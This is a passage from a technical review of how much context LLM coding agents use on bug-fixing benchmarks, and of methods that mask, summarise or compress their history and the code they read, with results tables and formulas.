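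Jiang and colleagues used a search-and-replace format. The model copies the lines to be changed and writes their replacement, and a program then finds the copied text in the file. *Diff-XYZ* (2025), a benchmark of patch formats, points out that this way the model doesn't have to predict line numbers or match the lengths in a header. However, the copied lines must match the file exactly.

In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), models were far less accurate when they used edit formats that depend on line numbers than when they rewrote the code in full, even if they could see a number beside every line. But rewriting can also lower performance on real files. When Jimenez and colleagues had Claude 2 regenerate whole files in 2023, its resolve rate fell from 4.8% to 2.2%.

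### A 64,000-token prompt that contains every necessary file

The most pessimistic recent result comes from *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026), by Raju, Ji and colleagues at SambaNova Systems, an AI hardware company. To find out whether good agent scores show that a model can reason over long stretches of code, they tested models on the same benchmark both as agents and with a large part of the repository in one prompt.

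When run as agents in mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-nano resolved 31% of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, DeepSeek-R1-0528 resolved 30.3% and Qwen3-32B resolved 15.2%. Most of these runs used fewer than 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, so Raju and colleagues argued that the agents had never needed long context.

They then built long prompts for 100 Verified tasks, filling each to 64,000 tokens with the pieces of repository code that BM25 ranked highest. They also added any file from the gold patch that the search had missed, so every prompt had a gold-file recall of 100%. Each model had to write a patch in one attempt, without searching or running anything. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, also covered prompts of 128,000 tokens.

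Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model for programming, resolved 7% of the tasks at 64,000 tokens. GPT-5-nano resolved none.

Raju and colleagues read the failed patches and found that many were malformed. Some named files that do not exist in the repository, and others had headers that did not match their contents. In a task from the charting library Matplotlib, for example, GPT-5-nano wrote a patch with the header `@@ -159,26 +159,37 @@`, which means that 26 lines become 37, but the text below it was too short for those numbers. After checking by hand that their own software had not caused such errors, the researchers concluded that the prompts exceeded the models' "effective reasoning capacity" for debugging a whole repository.

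### Length was not the only thing that changed

With 100 tasks, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so chance cannot explain the fall from 31%. But GPT-5-nano's two runs differed in several ways.

| | As an agent | From one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve rate | 31% | 0% |
| Context | Starts small and grows, mostly to under 30,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens from the start |
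| Feedback | Can search, run code and correct mistakes | None |
| Patch | Computed from the edited files | Written by the model, with line numbers |

To isolate the effect of length, Raju and colleagues would have needed to run GPT-5-nano on short prompts too, with one attempt and the same patch format. Neither version of the paper reports such a run, so the published results don't show whether length caused the fall. If GPT-5-nano scored 25% with 10,000-token prompts, length would explain most of the fall, but if it still scored near zero, length did no harm.

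The malformed patches do not prove that the long prompt was at fault, because models also write them from short prompts. In 2023, the grader could not apply Claude 2's patches on more than half of its tasks, with contexts far below 64,000 tokens. When Sam-Bodden was preparing the experiment described above this year, seven of the first nine patches that a model wrote as unified diffs failed to apply. After Sam-Bodden switched to search-and-replace edits, with up to two more tries after a failed match, only one or two of the 70 tasks in each run ended with an empty patch. A long prompt may well make such errors more common, since the model has more files to confuse and more lines to count. Raju and colleagues do not report what share of the patches could be applied, so we cannot tell how often a sensible repair failed because of its header.

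Strong models can score well when they have to write a unified diff without feedback, at least when the prompt is short. In *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 resolved 49.3% of recent issues and Claude Opus 5 resolved 46.3% by writing diffs from about 12,000 tokens of gold files. These results don't show how well GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, would do with the same prompts.

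The conclusion is also limited because Raju and colleagues tested only GPT-5-nano both as an agent and with a long prompt. They give no agent score to compare with Qwen3-Coder's 7%, and they left DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B out of the long-prompt test because they lacked the computing power to run them at that length. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older than GPT-5-nano but much larger, resolved 25% of LongCodeBench's tasks at 64,000 tokens, two points more than at 32,000. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, it also did slightly better from one very long prompt than as an agent. Both results are evidence against a general claim that language models cannot repair code from 64,000 tokens.

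The revised paper drops the 128,000-token set and explains why some models are missing, but does not change the main comparison. Its narrower argument is convincing. If an agent solves a task without ever having more than 30,000 tokens in its context, its success is not evidence that it can use 200,000.

### No repetition with the strongest models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with a leading model from this year. This matters because the models have changed so much. In September, the testing company Vals AI recorded a score of 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold in which GPT-5-nano scored 31%. Because the 97.0% is an agent's score, it doesn't show how well the model would do with a single long prompt.

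LongCodeBench has not filled the gap either. Its published repair results include no models newer than early 2025. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the benchmark but uses only its multiple-choice questions, on which older models already did well at a million tokens.

A convincing replication would give one strong model the same tasks at several prompt lengths, always include the files changed by the reference fix, and ask for both search-and-replace edits and unified diffs. It would report how often patches apply alongside the resolve rate. It should also avoid SWE-bench Verified, since models may have memorised its fixes.

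## How much context do agents use, and do they need all of it?

An agent that has to find the faulty code on its own usually finishes a repair with tens of thousands of tokens in its context, far fewer than current models accept. It processes many times that number over the whole run because the model processes the entire history again at every step. In most experiments, agents that lost much of their older history still fixed nearly as many bugs and cost less to run. A few agents did much worse, and very tight context limits hurt every model's performance.

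### Short conversations, large totals

Suppose that each step adds *t* tokens to the history, counting both the model's message and the output of its command. After *n* steps the conversation is *nt* tokens long. But the model processes *t* tokens at the first step, 2*t* at the second and so on, so the total for the run is

$$t + 2t + \dots + nt = \frac{t\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the context, a ten-step run ends with 20,000 tokens in the context and processes 110,000 across all steps. A twenty-step run ends with 40,000 and processes 420,000. Doubling the number of steps doubles the final context length but almost quadruples the number of tokens processed.

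Rearranged, the formula gives a run's final length as about 2*T*/(*n* + 1), where *T* is the total number of tokens processed and *n* is the number of steps. Shi and colleagues published average totals and step counts for their mini-SWE-agent runs, including those without localisation guidance. For GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified, the estimate is 2 × 138,700 / 13.2, or about 21,000 tokens.

| Tasks | Model | Total tokens | Steps | Estimated final context |
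|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | GPT-5.6 Luna | 138,700 | 12.2 | 21,000 |
| Verified | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 573,900 | 47.3 | 24,000 |
| Verified | DeepSeek-v4 Flash | 1,500,000 | 43.6 | 67,000 |
| Defects4J | GPT-5.6 Luna | 129,400 | 9.5 | 25,000 |
| Defects4J | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 292,400 | 26.8 | 21,000 |
| Defects4J | DeepSeek-v4 Flash | 802,000 | 25.3 | 61,000 |
| Pro, bugs only | GPT-5.6 Luna | 211,300 | 12.9 | 30,000 |
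| Multimodal | GPT-5.6 Luna | 231,900 | 12.9 | 33,000 |

The last column is a rough estimate from averages and is probably too high for a typical run. A few very long runs raise the average total much more than they raise the average number of steps. The formula also leaves out the opening instructions, which the model rereads at every step.

Still, the formula fits the one case where researchers measured all three quantities. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected runs on Verified that averaged 48,400 tokens and 40 steps. The formula predicts a total of 992,000 tokens, and they measured 1.0 million.

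On Verified, Gemini and Luna end with contexts of similar size, but Gemini processes four times as many tokens because it takes about four times as many steps. Even DeepSeek's 67,000 tokens would fill about a third of a 200,000-token window. An agent that uses 1.5 million tokens on a bug therefore doesn't necessarily need a million-token window.

The total matters mainly for cost. AI companies charge less for text that the model has already processed, because they keep the intermediate results in a cache. For the models tested in *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a new input token cost roughly five to six times as much as a cached one. But agents reread so much that cached tokens still make up most of the bill. When GLM 5.1, an open model, worked on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rereading accounted for $0.43 of the average $0.55 per task.

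Epoch AI allows each run in its SWE-bench Verified tests up to 20 million cached tokens and two million uncached ones. It has seen runs reach those limits only when something went wrong, such as a model getting stuck in a loop.

The cache also makes it harder to save money by shortening the history. If a program changes a passage, the model has to process everything after it again at full price. Shortening saves money only if the removed tokens would have cost more than this extra processing.

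### Why failed runs are longer

Raju and colleagues measured conversation lengths directly and found that most stayed under 20,000 tokens, close to the estimate for Luna. Solved tasks had shorter conversations. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,538 tokens on the tasks it solved and 15,554 on those it failed, and Qwen3-32B averaged 8,854 and 17,627. They took this as a sign of diminishing returns from additional context.

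The same pattern would appear even if length did no harm, because harder bugs take more steps and agents fail on them more often. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy bugs, using 8,000 tokens on each, and solves 80. It also attempts 100 hard bugs, using 18,000 tokens on each, and solves 20. Its solved runs then average 10,000 tokens and its failed runs 16,000, although solved and failed runs within each group are the same length. Failure can also make a run longer, since an agent whose first fix doesn't work will keep searching and testing.

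To test whether a long history does harm, researchers have to change the history while keeping the task and model the same. The 64,000-token single-prompt test by Raju and colleagues also removed the agent's tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the history. Experiments that shorten an agent's history during the run come much closer to isolating it.

### How much of the code that agents read is relevant?

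*ContextBench* (2026) measures how much of the code that agents retrieve is useful by comparing it with the code that human developers judged necessary for the fix. Its 1,136 tasks come from Verified, Pro and two multilingual benchmarks. The selection favours difficult tasks, meaning those that few agents had solved or whose fixes touch distant parts of the repository.

For each task, a developer used the gold patch to trace and mark the code that the changes depend on, such as the functions they call and the classes they inherit from. GPT-5 then tried to write a fix using only the marked code, usually with five attempts. If one attempt passed all the tests, a second developer removed any redundant code from the marked set. If none did, two more developers repeated the marking independently, and all three agreed on a final version. The final marked code averages about 460 lines in four files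 per task.

This answer key covers more than the lines a patch changes, so an agent gets credit for reading a helper function it needed to understand. It is also fairly stable, since the code marked as necessary overlapped by 95% on average for 82 tasks with two equivalent patches. That check did not cover patches that fix a bug in a quite different way, which might need different code.

The evaluation software records the file and line range each time an agent opens code, then compares those lines with the marked ones. Before submitting a patch, the agent must also list the code it considers essential. ContextBench uses that list to estimate how much of the relevant code an agent saw but did not use, and calls the loss a "usage drop". Four models produced these results in mini-SWE-agent on a 500-task subset:

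| Model | Line recall | Line precision | Usage drop | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 0.20 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 0.18 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 0.44 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 0.43 | 36.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude found about 60% of the necessary lines, but about two-thirds of what they retrieved was irrelevant. Gemini and Devstral retrieved less irrelevant code but missed more of the necessary lines. GPT-5 took about six retrieval steps of 119 lines each, while Devstral took 22 steps of 12 lines. Claude often went back to files it had already opened.

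An agent can search well and still have low precision, because it may have to read a function to find out that it is irrelevant, whereas the developers who marked the code already knew the fix. The usage drop is uncertain because it depends on the agent's own list of the passages it used. An agent can use a passage without listing it, or list one that had no effect on its patch.

ContextBench argues that retrieving more of the relevant code leads to more fixes. Of its four models, the two with higher recall resolved more tasks, but this is weak evidence because there are so few models and they differ in many other ways. A comparison of five scaffolds, all running GPT-5, does not support the argument. Mini-SWE-agent had the highest line recall (60.6%) but came fourth in resolve rate. Prometheus, which searches a graph of the repository, had lower recall (58.4%) and the lowest precision (19.5%),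 yet resolved the most tasks (51.2%).

### Masking, summarising and rewriting old steps

Code that an agent needed to read at one step may be useless ten steps later. Xiao and colleagues read 100 trajectories from Trae Agent, an open-source coding agent, and found unneeded text in nearly all of them. Some text was useless from the start, such as lists of cache files. Some was redundant, as when the agent edited a file and its command repeated the old code it had already read, then the tool's reply repeated the new code. Other text was no longer needed, such as the contents of files that the agent opened while looking for the fault and then ruled out.

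Tool outputs took up 63% of the tokens in these trajectories, so most shortening methods start there. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared two common methods in SWE-agent:

- Masking replaces each tool output older than the last ten steps with a short note that some lines are missing. The model's own reasoning and commands stay. In the SymPy task, the history would still show that the agent had searched for `kernS`, but not the list of matches. The history keeps growing, only more slowly.
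- Summarising waits until 31 steps have built up, then has a language model condense the oldest 21, together with any earlier summary. The last ten steps stay unchanged. This keeps the history from growing indefinitely, but each summary costs money.

Lindenbauer and colleagues ran each method on all 500 Verified tasks, with up to 250 steps per task. "Thinking" means the model wrote out extra reasoning before it acted. Each cell gives the resolve rate and the average cost per task.

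| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

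In the first four rows, neither method changed the resolve rate by more than about three points, and masking usually halved the cost. Savings were small for Qwen3-32B with thinking because its runs were already short.

The last row is an exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking solved 20 fewer tasks with masking and 45 fewer with summarising, and both declines were statistically significant. Lindenbauer and colleagues' conclusion that shortening the history does not significantly reduce performance therefore doesn't hold for this configuration. The same model without thinking did slightly better with a shortened history, so it is risky to assume that a method tested on one model will be safe on another.

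Summarising cost more than masking in four of the five configurations, partly because it made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off averaged 52 steps with summaries, compared with 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the total cost.

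An agent can also mask old outputs throughout and summarise only after a much longer wait. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

Settings that work in one scaffold don't always work in another. When Lindenbauer and colleagues used the ten-step window in OpenHands, performance fell sharply, and masking matched summarising only after they widened the window to 58 steps. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed commands in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten steps of OpenHands history may contain less useful information.

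#### A second model that edits the history

Xiao and colleagues built AgentDiet, which uses a cheaper model to rewrite an agent's old steps. After each new step, GPT-5 mini is given the step from two steps earlier, along with its neighbours. If that step is longer than 500 tokens, GPT-5 mini replaces whatever seems useless, redundant or expired with a short note. AgentDiet keeps the new version only if it saves more than 500 tokens. In one task from pytest, a Python testing tool, a step contained test results with a long list of passes and a single failure. The rewritten step kept the failure and shrank from 1,995 tokens to 259.

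They tested AgentDiet on 200 Verified tasks and on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, a set of 300 tasks in seven other languages:

| Tasks | Model | Resolve rate: full history | With AgentDiet | Cost: full history | With AgentDiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.5% | 66.5% | $0.54 | $0.42 |
| Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.5% | 52.0% | $0.39 | $0.29 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.0% | 39.0% | $1.28 | $0.93 |
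| Multi-SWE-bench Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.7% | 22.7% | $0.70 | $0.45 |

The resolve rates differ by only three or four tasks in each row. Input tokens fell by 40% to 60%, but cost fell by only 21% to 36%, because using GPT-5 mini adds cost and AgentDiet's edits disrupt the cache. With long histories on the multilingual tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated invalid commands until it reached the 100-step limit. AgentDiet reduced the number of runs that reached the limit from 66 to 26, although Gemini solved only three more tasks.

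Xiao and colleagues also tried cruder edits on 100 Verified tasks to check whether the careful rewriting mattered. The agent solved 65 tasks with its full history and 65 with GPT-5 mini's rewriting. It solved 64 when a program instead deleted a random 75% of the tokens in each long, older step, and 58 when the program deleted those steps completely. Both kinds of deletion increased the average run from about 40 steps to 45, as the agent reran commands to recover what it had lost.

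An agent can tolerate having a file's contents deleted from its context because it can reopen the file in the repository. The same deletion could be much more harmful to a model working from a single prompt, which has no way to get the contents back.

### Automatic summarising in recent agents

According to *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic, automatically compact their history when it approaches the limit of the context window. This would seldom happen on ordinary Verified tasks, since a 67,000-token history is well below the limit of a 200,000-token window. Researchers therefore set lower limits to make agents compact their histories more often.

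Nguyen and colleagues tested Claude Code's summarising with the open model GLM 5.3 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the default 200,000-token setting, the agent completed 73.0% of the tasks. When they made summarising start earlier, so that the context peaked at about 45,000 tokens on average, it completed 71.0%. Repeated runs varied by three points or more, so the difference could be due to chance.

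With CliffCompaction, the paper's own method, the agent completed 76.7% of tasks at the same context size. When the context reaches a set limit, CliffCompaction deletes tool outputs longer than 500 characters, shortens the model's commands and reasoning, and keeps the most recent steps whole, without rewriting anything. The next time the context fills up, it discards the old shortened history completely instead of shortening it again.

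Nguyen and colleagues argue that deletion can be safer than a summary. A model may treat a mostly accurate summary as complete and not reopen the file, so it misses what the summary left out. If the output is plainly missing, the model can repeat the command. Xiao and colleagues' agents coped well with random deletion, which fits this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

On SWE-bench Verified, Nguyen and colleagues ran CliffCompaction in mini-SWE-agent with several limits:

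| Model | No shortening | 32,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 67.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.9% | 71.0% | 69.5% | 64.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 71.4% | 68.8% | 69.3% | 65.1% |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 69.8% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 43.2% | 43.6% | 41.2% | 30.7% |

A limit of 32,000 tokens made little difference to most models, perhaps because many runs never reached it. At 16,000 tokens, all five models lost between 1.3 and 2.3 points. Each loss is small enough to be chance, but the fact that all five models lost points suggests that this limit does lower scores slightly. At 8,000 tokens, four models lost about six points and GLM 4.7 Flash lost more than twelve.

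The savings also varied by model. At a 16,000-token limit, the cost per task fell from $0.25 to $0.15 for GLM 5.1, but only from $0.19 to $0.17 for Kimi K2.6. Tightening the limit to 8,000 tokens raised Kimi K2.6's cost slightly, because frequent shortening disrupts the cache. Frequent summarising can cost more than keeping the full history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.6 completed 59.2% of tasks for $0.40 each with its full history, but only 43.0% for $0.60 each with summaries at an 8,000-token limit.

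Nguyen and colleagues also compared four methods at 16,000 tokens on Verified, using two newer models. "Clearing, then summarising" is their reconstruction of Claude Code's approach, which empties old tool outputs first and writes a summary only if that isn't enough. A sliding window drops the oldest steps.

| Method | Kimi K2.7 | Change in cost | GLM 5.2 | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 72.8% | +9% | 72.9% | +7% |
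| Summarising | 70.3% | −23% | 70.3% | −23% |
| Clearing, then summarising | 71.0% | −17% | 72.7% | −23% |
| CliffCompaction | 71.3% | −21% | 72.6% | −23% |

The sliding window had the highest resolve rate but cost more than keeping the full history, because each time it drops a step from near the start, the model has to process the rest again at full price. The resolve rates are close together, and repeated runs differed by up to about two points, so the methods differ more clearly in cost than in resolve rate.

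Summarising may help more when an agent would otherwise run out of room. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), from the developers of a summarising tool, compares paired runs on Verified with the tool off and on, counting only pairs in which at least one run grew long enough to trigger summarising. In the first 60 pairs, the agent solved 27 tasks without summaries and 35 with them. In another 42 pairs, it solved 15 without and 19 with. Neither gain is statistically significant at the 5% level. Runs could end because the context window was full, so part of any benefit may come from avoiding that failure.

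#### Training a model to choose the moment

A fixed limit can interrupt an agent while it still needs the details of its investigation. Zhang and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to decide when to replace its history with a summary, for example after finding the fault and before starting the repair. Prompting alone had not worked because the untrained model rarely chose to summarise. Xiao and colleagues had the same trouble with Claude 4 Sonnet, which carried on looking for the bug even when they gave it a tool for erasing old steps and told it to use nothing else.

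In the first stage of training, a stronger model corrected Qwen's decisions while Qwen worked, including when it summarised, what it wrote and what it did next. Qwen learned from 1,052 of these corrected trajectories. In the second stage, it attempted more repair tasks and received a reward only when its patch passed the tests.

In a Django task, a summary written after the first stage mentioned an unresolved syntax error but included an instruction to finish anyway, and the patch failed because of that error. After the second stage, the model's summary for the same task listed the edits as complete and checking them as the next step, and that patch passed.

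On Verified, the original model resolved 30.4% of tasks with its full history and 28.8% when a 16,000-token limit triggered the summaries. The fully trained model resolved 39.6%, although every run would have fitted in its 256,000-token window without shortening.

Most of that 9.2-point gain probably came from training the model to fix bugs rather than from summarising. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran the same trained model but ignored its requests to summarise. With a spending limit of $4 per task, summarising added only 1.9 points. With a limit of $0.10, it added 19.9 points, because a shorter history let the agent take more steps within the limit.

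## How do compression methods shorten code?

Context compression shortens the text a model receives by deleting, selecting or summarising parts of it. To be safe for bug fixing, it has to keep the code that needs changing word for word, along with any other code the fix depends on. The main methods differ in the unit they keep or delete, from single tokens to whole files, and in how they select which units to keep.

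Retrieval searches the whole repository and ranks pieces of code by their similarity to the issue. The keyword formula BM25 compares words, while dense retrieval uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, so it can match "log in" with "authenticate". Retrieval leaves the text of each piece intact but may choose the wrong pieces. Pruning starts from a context that an earlier step assembled and cuts it to fit the token budget, the number of context tokens allowed for a task. This may damage the text, and pruning cannot add a file that the earlier step missed.

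### One file cut four ways

Suppose the `first_word` function from earlier sits in this file, and the issue reports that it crashes on empty text:

```
MAX_LENGTH = 80

def first_word(text):
    if len(text) > MAX_LENGTH:
        text = text[:MAX_LENGTH]
    return text.split()[0]

def count_words(text):
    return len(text.split())
```

The shortened versions below are invented, but they resemble what real methods produce. A method that deletes tokens might leave this:

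```
MAX_LENGTH 80
def first_word(text
 len(text > MAX_LENGTH
 text[:MAX_LENGTH
 return text.split[0
```

A person can still guess what the function does, but a patch has to quote the line it replaces, and `return text.split[0` does not exist in the file.

A method that deletes whole lines leaves the remaining lines exact:

```
def first_word(text):
    (2 lines omitted)
    return text.split()[0]
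```

A method that keeps whole functions would show all four lines of `first_word` and replace the rest with a marker such as `# ...`. The compressed code would include the name `MAX_LENGTH` but not its value. Some methods work on blocks, which are groups of neighbouring lines within a function. A method that selects whole files would keep all of `words.py` unchanged and omit most other files. That is the safest choice for this bug, but it wastes tokens if the file has 5,000 lines.

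### Deleting tokens

Several methods rely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text *q* of *N* tokens that follows a context *c*,

$$\text{PPL}(q \mid c) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(q_i \mid q_{<i}, c)\right)$$

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the context and the tokens before it. If the model assigns every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If a helpful context raises each probability to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2.

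The original LLMLingua uses a small language model to compute each token's perplexity and deletes the most predictable tokens, on the theory that another model can understand the text without them. This theory suits English better than code, because a closing bracket is easy to predict but the program won't run without it.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMLingua-2*, replaced perplexity with a model trained to recognise words worth keeping. They had two objections to perplexity. It wasn't designed for compression, and a model that reads from left to right scores each word without seeing what comes after it. They built the replacement in three steps:

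1. GPT-4 shortened transcripts of meetings, in chunks of up to 512 tokens. Its instructions allowed it to delete words but not to add, change or reorder them.
2. A program matched each shortened chunk with the original and labelled every original word "preserve" or "discard". GPT-4 sometimes broke the rules, so they removed the examples with the most new words or the worst matches.
3. A small model that reads the text on both sides of a word learned to predict the labels.

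LLMLingua-2 gives each word a probability of being worth keeping. To shorten a prompt to a quarter of its length, it keeps the quarter of the words with the highest probabilities, in their original order. It doesn't use the question to choose them, so a program can compress a document once and reuse it for many questions. However, the document loses the same words whichever bug the model has to fix.

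LLMLingua-2 was trained on meetings, which seems a poor preparation for code. In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang and colleagues show how it shortened the opening lines of a randomly chosen Python file. The line `import pathlib` became `pathlib`, and `from cabinetry import route` became `from route`. Words like "import" and "from" are instructions in Python, though they carry little information in speech.

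#### Taking the question into account

*LongLLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends LLMLingua so that the question influences which parts of the documents are kept. For bug fixing, the question is the issue and the documents are pieces of source code. The method has four steps.

LongLLMLingua first ranks the documents by how well each one helps a small model predict the question, then drops the lowest-ranked ones entirely. Ranking them by how well the model predicts each document from the question works poorly, because most of a long document is unrelated to the question and the scores are therefore similar.

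It then puts the most relevant documents first, because models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. It also keeps a larger share of the tokens in those documents.

Within each document, it scores every token *x*ᵢ by its contrastive perplexity, which is how much easier the token becomes to predict once the model has read the question:

$$s_i = \text{PPL}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \text{PPL}(x_i \mid \text{question}, x_{<i})$$

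Suppose the token `split` has a perplexity of 50 without the issue and 5 with it. Its score is the difference, 45, so LongLLMLingua keeps it. If `return` has a perplexity of 2 either way, its score is 0, and LongLLMLingua deletes it. This method finds tokens related to the issue, but a patch also has to reproduce the ordinary tokens between them.

Finally, a program tries to repair damaged names in the model's answer. If the shortened prompt contained "Wilhelmgen" and the answer repeats it, the program looks up the original text and restores "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".

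### Ranking functions and blocks by perplexity

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *LongCodeZip*, designed a compressor specifically for code, to catch dependencies that a similarity search misses. If a programmer asks for a function called `get_email_by_id`, a search easily finds the existing `get_account_by_id` because the names are alike. But a function called `train_model` may need settings from a class called `Config`, which the search can miss because the two share almost no words.

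LongCodeZip therefore scores a piece of code *c* by how much it lowers the perplexity of the instruction *q*:

$$\text{score}(c) = \text{PPL}(q) - \text{PPL}(q \mid c)$$

A function that lowers the perplexity from 10 to 2, as in the earlier example, scores 8. A language model is trained on many programs in which training code uses a configuration class, so `Config` can score well without sharing any words with the instruction.

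The method first splits the code into functions and classes, ranks them by this score and keeps the best ones, replacing the rest with placeholders. This first stage keeps somewhat more code than the final budget allows, because a second stage cuts it further. For code completion, the budget was 2,000 tokens and the second stage kept 80% of its input, so the first stage kept 2,000 / 0.8 = 2,500 tokens.

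The second stage trims the functions that remain. LongCodeZip calculates the perplexity of each line and starts a new block wherever it jumps. Lines that belong together make each other easier to predict, so a jump often means that the function has moved on to something else. Functions under five lines stay whole. Longer ones share the remaining budget according to their relevance:

$$R_i = R_{\text{base}} \left(1 + \beta\,(2a_i - 1)\right)$$

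*R*ᵢ is the share of function *i*'s tokens that the method keeps, *R*_base is the average share, and *a*ᵢ is the function's score rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the average share is 40% and *β* is 0.5, the most relevant function keeps 60% of its tokens and the least relevant keeps 20%. The method then adjusts the shares so that the total fits the budget.

Choosing the blocks is then a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to pack the most value into a limited space. Suppose that a function may keep 100 tokens and has three blocks:

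| Block | Tokens | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Check the input | 70 | 0.9 |
| Open the file | 50 | 0.6 |
| Read the rows | 50 | 0.5 |

The most relevant block would leave no room for another, so LongCodeZip keeps the other two, whose relevance adds up to 1.1. The calculation doesn't account for variables that one block defines and another uses, so LongCodeZip can keep a line that uses a variable but delete the variable's definition.

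Most of LongCodeZip's benefit comes from how it ranks functions. In a code-completion test, it scored 57.6 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the completed code matches the real code. Ranking functions by similarity instead of perplexity lowered the score to 49.7, and ranking them at random lowered it to 39.8. Removing the whole second stage lowered it only to 56.1.

### Choosing lines for an agent's current goal

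*SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shortens the output of an agent's commands before it enters the history. The paper reports that commands for reading and searching files accounted for 76% of the tokens when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran in mini-SWE-agent. Filtering the output before the model reads it should leave the cache intact, unlike editing old steps.

An agent needs different information from a file as a repair progresses, so SWE-Pruner lets it attach a question, such as "How is authentication handled?", to any command it runs. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters then gives each token of the output a score between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the question. SWE-Pruner averages the scores across each line and keeps the lines that average more than 0.5. Averaging prevents a single high-scoring token from keeping an irrelevant line, but it can also remove a long line in which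 only one name is relevant. If the agent asks no question, it gets the full output.

To train the small model, Wang and colleagues had a larger one write questions about code from 5,945 repositories, answer them, and cite the lines it had used. The questions covered nine kinds of work, including debugging, refactoring and adding features. Another model threw out poor examples, leaving 61,184. The instructions for citing lines were meant to keep the code's structure intact. In this example, only `B1` answers the question:

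```
1  if cond:
2      A1
3      A2
4  else:
5      B1
```

The correct citation is lines 1, 4 and 5, because `B1` alone would not show when it runs. In training, the small model also learns to treat neighbouring tokens alike, so it tends to keep or delete whole passages.

Wang and colleagues warn the agent that the filtered text may lack details. They advise it to print line numbers so that it can notice gaps, and to reread the surrounding lines without supplying a question if it needs them.

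### SWEzze: learning what a fix needs

Perplexity and relevance scores measure how closely code relates to an issue, not whether a fix needs it. In *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026) tested whether code was needed by removing it from the context, asking a model for a patch and running the tests. Repeating this process for every new bug would be much too slow, so they trained a small model called SWEzze to predict the results.

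Their method assumes that an earlier step has found the fault and collected code around it. For a given issue, fault location and starting context *C*, a part of *C* is a sufficient context if a model that receives it, along with the issue and the location, writes a patch that passes the tests. It is a minimal sufficient context if removing any single element would also make it insufficient.

A "minimal" context here is one that needs all its pieces, though it may not be the smallest possible. For example, two helper functions may be useless separately but sufficient together, while a third function does the same job alone. The pair is still minimal because removing either helper would make it insufficient. Finding the smallest sufficient context would require testing every combination of pieces, and 50 pieces have more than a quadrillion combinations.

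#### Finding a context that works

Jia and colleagues sampled 10,000 issues from SWE-smith, a large collection of training tasks, and used Agentless to build a starting context for each. They divided every context into files, functions and blocks, so that deleting a unit would leave readable code. A placeholder marks each deletion and gives the number of missing lines.

Next, they gave each unit *u* a priority score:

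$$\Phi(u) = w_p\,G(u) + w_c \log(1 + L(u)) + w_s\,S(u)$$

*G*(*u*) is 1 if the unit comes from a file that the gold patch (the developers' fix) changes and 0 otherwise. *L*(*u*) is the number of the unit's lines that the failing tests run, and the logarithm keeps tests that run half the codebase from dominating the score. *S*(*u*) measures how many names the unit shares with the gold patch. The weights *w* set the importance of each part. Using the gold patch is acceptable because the score only helps to build the training data.

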